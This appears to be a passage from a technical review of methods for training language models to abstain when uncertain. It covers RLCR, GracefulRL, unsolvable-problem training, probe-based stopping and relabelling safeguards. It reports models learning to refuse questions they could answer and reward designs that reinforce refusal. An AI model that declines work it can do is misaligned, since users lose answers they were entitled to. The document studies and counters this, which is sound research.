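Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with α = 2 on the same mixture of hard and easy questions that had made it stop answering. In three runs, the share of easy questions on which the model's confidence exceeded the 0.82 threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. One run with the 7B model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

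The smaller model would still have withheld answers to about a fifth of the questions it could answer well. With a different optimiser and a shorter run, its coverage reached only about 60%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component, so they did not test confidence stated in words.

RLCR uses the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues report that it improved both accuracy and calibration, which is how well confidence matches actual success. But confidence was often badly off on unfamiliar subjects, and a model could be highly confident in several contradictory answers.

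When Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with RLCR, its accuracy on AIME competition problems peaked around step 400 and then fell, while its Brier score kept improving. The weak reward for attempting hard questions at α = 1 may have contributed to the drop, but the researchers did not test a larger α.

Later work changes the training signal for the model's confidence reports. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains answers and confidence with separate signals. Its confidence target combines each attempt's result with the success rate of the whole group of attempts, which estimates the model's ability better than one result does. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the RLCR reward and also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

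Developers who worry most about lost attempts could also choose a reward that penalises slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed several such rewards, and the models trained with them tended towards overconfidence.

### Keeping rare successes valuable

Withholding an answer works only if nothing has happened yet. An agent that has already deleted a file can't take it back by reporting low confidence, so it has to learn when to stop acting. GracefulRL, the training method that Arora and colleagues developed, keeps refusal (or another safe fallback) as an action but changes what training maximises:

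(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error)).

Here c is again both the value of the fallback and the answering threshold. Only success counts when c = 0, and only avoiding errors counts when c = 1.

In ordinary training, the push towards success is proportional to the probability of success, P, which is tiny when the model nearly always refuses. Using log P cancels that tiny factor, because the slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P. For example, suppose a simple model with one adjustable number per outcome succeeds 0.1% of the time, errs 0.1% and refuses 99.8%. With c = 0.4, the push towards success is about 0.0006 in ordinary training and about 0.6 in GracefulRL.

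The method estimates this push from a group of attempts. The successful attempts share a credit of 1 − c equally, so a lone success gets all of it. All attempts that avoided an error share a further credit of c.

A group of attempts with no successes still provides no push towards success. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 97% of groups of 32 attempts would contain no successes. In the maze experiment with c = 0.8, training with groups of 16 or 32 attempts collapsed to the fallback, while groups of 64 preserved some success. The proof that the push survives applies to the average over all possible attempts, not to small groups.

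### How much GracefulRL gives up

Arora and colleagues used five instructions in their mathematics training, ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses, and gave each its own value of c, from 0 to 0.8. On AIME, the 4B model's errors fell from 79.1% under the first instruction to 8.9% under the last, and its successes fell by 3.1 percentage points.

Because both figures come from the same model, comparing them is a rough forced-answer test. The model succeeded on at most 20.9% of attempts under the first instruction, so it lost at least one in seven of its right answers.

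The model's answers were still wrong too often for the most cautious setting, c = 0.8, which corresponds to λ = 4. At that penalty, it scored at most 17.8 − 4 × 8.9 = −17.8 points per 100 questions, far better than always guessing but worse than declining everything. At λ = 1, the same results score up to +8.9.

The objective helps to explain this. Suppose the model is right with probability p whenever it answers, and training can change only how often it answers. The objective is then highest when the model answers a share

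(1 − c) / (1 − p)

of the time, or every time if p is at least c. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.2, it should answer a quarter of the time, although a strict threshold would have it always decline. The extra attempts cost points, but they also give the model a chance to improve.

GracefulRL had more successes than RLCR at the same error rate on the mathematics tests. The comparison used RLCR with equal weights, so it doesn't show how GracefulRL would do against the version with α = 2.

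In Minesweeper, rewarding the fallback could even increase success:

| Value of the fallback | Games won | Games lost to a mine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |

Without the fallback reward, the model made more errors late in the game, when a risky move was often its only chance of a reward. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely led the model to positions that were easier to finish. They did not test coding agents or other long tasks.

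### Refusing only what is impossible

Another design avoids false labels by taking its refusal examples from tasks that nobody can solve. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) pairs solvable problems with unsolvable ones. In a maze, for example, a program blocks a square that every route passes through, then confirms that no route remains. For number puzzles, a program tries every possible expression to check whether any of them works. These labels are true for any model, so they stay true as the model improves. The labels for mathematics problems are less certain, because a language model both inserted contradictions into the problems and checked them.

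The model can answer the problem, call it unsolvable, or say it is "beyond my capabilities". The model earns 1 point for a right answer or for correctly identifying an unsolvable problem, and loses half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. Other wrong answers earn 0.

The half-point penalty is meant to stop the model from calling everything unsolvable. If the model solves 10% of solvable problems, then without the penalty it should attempt a problem only when it puts the chance of unsolvability below 9%. The penalty raises that limit to 37.5%. But about 45% of the training problems were unsolvable, so if this model couldn't tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, it would still do best by calling them all unsolvable.

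In the experiments, the models did learn to tell them apart. The table gives average percentages across six kinds of problem.

| Model and training | Solvable problems right | Unsolvable problems identified |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B**, original | 48.4 | 36.3 |
| Solvable problems only, 120 steps | 65.9 | 41.7 |
| Both kinds, 120 steps | 62.5 | 85.4 |
| Both kinds, 320 steps | 69.5 | 90.9 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B**, original | 24.5 | 37.6 |
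| Solvable problems only, 60 steps | 27.9 | 1.5 |
| Both kinds, 60 steps | 26.9 | 75.9 |
| Both kinds, 360 steps | 28.3 | 79.4 |

Including unsolvable problems in training lowered accuracy on solvable ones by 3.4 points for the larger model and 1 point for the smaller one, compared with training for the same number of steps without them. That loss is small relative to the large gain in honesty. However, the test problems were of the same kinds as the training problems, so it's unclear whether the skill carries over to other tasks.

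This training teaches the model to say "this cannot be done", which is different from "I can't". When the model says "I can't", the method gives a reward proportional to τ − β, where β is the share of correct replies in the current group and τ is a target that rises towards 1. This reward is therefore smaller on tasks where the model does well.

Refusals also lower β, which is the weakness of this design. Suppose τ is 1, a refusal earns exactly τ − β, and the model is right 60% of the time when it answers. If it always answers, β is about 0.6 and a refusal earns 0.4, so answering is better. If it refuses 15 times out of 16, β is at most 0.06 and a refusal earns at least 0.94, so refusing is better. Training could therefore reinforce whichever habit the model already has. The 4B model did not slide into constant refusal, giving "beyond my capabilities" replies only 8% of the time, but measuring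 β only on attempts that produced an answer would be safer.

### Stopping without retraining

Developers can also leave the model's weights unchanged and add a rule for when to stop. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Knowing When to Quit*, which has the same title as the paper by Guan and colleagues. They let a model finish many solutions and graded the final answers. They then trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal state, to predict from each point in a solution whether the final answer would be right. When the predicted chance falls below a cut-off, the system stops the attempt.

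They tested the rule on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 43% of the problems right when no attempts were stopped. When the rule stopped 90% of attempts, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative. One alternative, fine-tuning the model to choose between answering and abstaining, often did no better than answering everything.

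A model can be highly accurate on the problems it still answers while solving far fewer problems overall. At that strict setting, Qwen answered only about 9 of every 100 problems correctly, instead of 43.

A milder setting on GSM8K stopped 10% of attempts and raised accuracy among the answers given from 87% or 88% to about 92%. The model then got roughly 83 of every 100 questions right, so about half of the stopped attempts would have succeeded. The gain is close to nothing at λ = 1 but substantial at λ = 4. Unlike refusal training, the rule is fully reversible, because lowering the cut-off brings the attempts back.

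The probe also worked on unfamiliar problems. A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench, and transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse. Both datasets contain mathematics problems, so this is a narrower test than moving between subjects such as puzzles and medicine.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, doubt that probes will stay reliable when questions change. Their rule counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the written reasoning and stops the model when they become unusually frequent. Developers set the limit using only well-posed problems. They record the highest frequency in each solution and, with 99 problems and a tolerated error of 5%, use the 95th smallest value as the limit. The chance of stopping on a new well-posed problem is then at most 5% if it resembles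 the old ones. Few methods limit lost attempts this explicitly, but this one targets badly posed questions rather than hard ones.

### Safeguards for refusal relabelling

Developers who still want to relabel failures can borrow from these designs.

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Several attempts before a label | Tested in fine-tuning, where models still lost right answers |
| Fresh labels as the model improves | Used in reinforcement learning, but not tested separately |
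| The same number of added refusals for every task | Proposal |
| A reserved share of compulsory attempts | Proposal for relabelling |
| Forced-answer checks during training | Tested as a measurement, not as a way to steer training |

For fine-tuning, the labelling rule should allow for chance. At λ = 1, a model should attempt a task it solves 60% of the time, but a rule that assigns "I can't" after four or fewer successes in eight attempts has a 41% chance of mislabelling that task. Lowering the cutoff to two successes cuts that chance to 5%, and the rule would still label 55% of the tasks that the model solves 30% of the time. Developers could leave tasks with three or four successes out of the refusal data.

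The labels should also come from the current model. Guan and colleagues do this by relabelling each new batch of failures, but their results don't show how much the fresh labels helped.

In this kind of reinforcement learning, hard tasks get more added refusals than easy ones, which biases training towards refusing. Filtering out the easy tasks would increase the bias, but adding the same number of refusals to every task would correct it. For example, the push towards refusing a puzzle solved 4 times in 16 is now 3.4, while the push against refusing one solved 12 times in 16 is 1.6. Adding four refusals to each puzzle would make both 1.6.

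Requiring the model to attempt a problem in some of its responses would help it keep learning tasks it can't yet solve reliably. Take the model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts but declines it 99% of the time. If four of every 16 responses had to be attempts, the chance of at least one success in the group would rise from 0.3% to about 8%. Training should compare these four responses only with one another, because wrong answers among them would otherwise make the refusals in the group look better.

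The final safeguard is to keep checking whether the model could have answered the questions it declines. A rough check needs far fewer than the 256 forced answers per question that Che and colleagues used. Five right answers out of five are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate on a question is above one half. A threshold of 0.82 requires 15 out of 15. If the model is declining many questions that pass this check, developers can lower the penalty or add fewer refusals. The checks need to start as soon as training does, because the models that Che and colleagues trained had almost stopped answering within ten steps.
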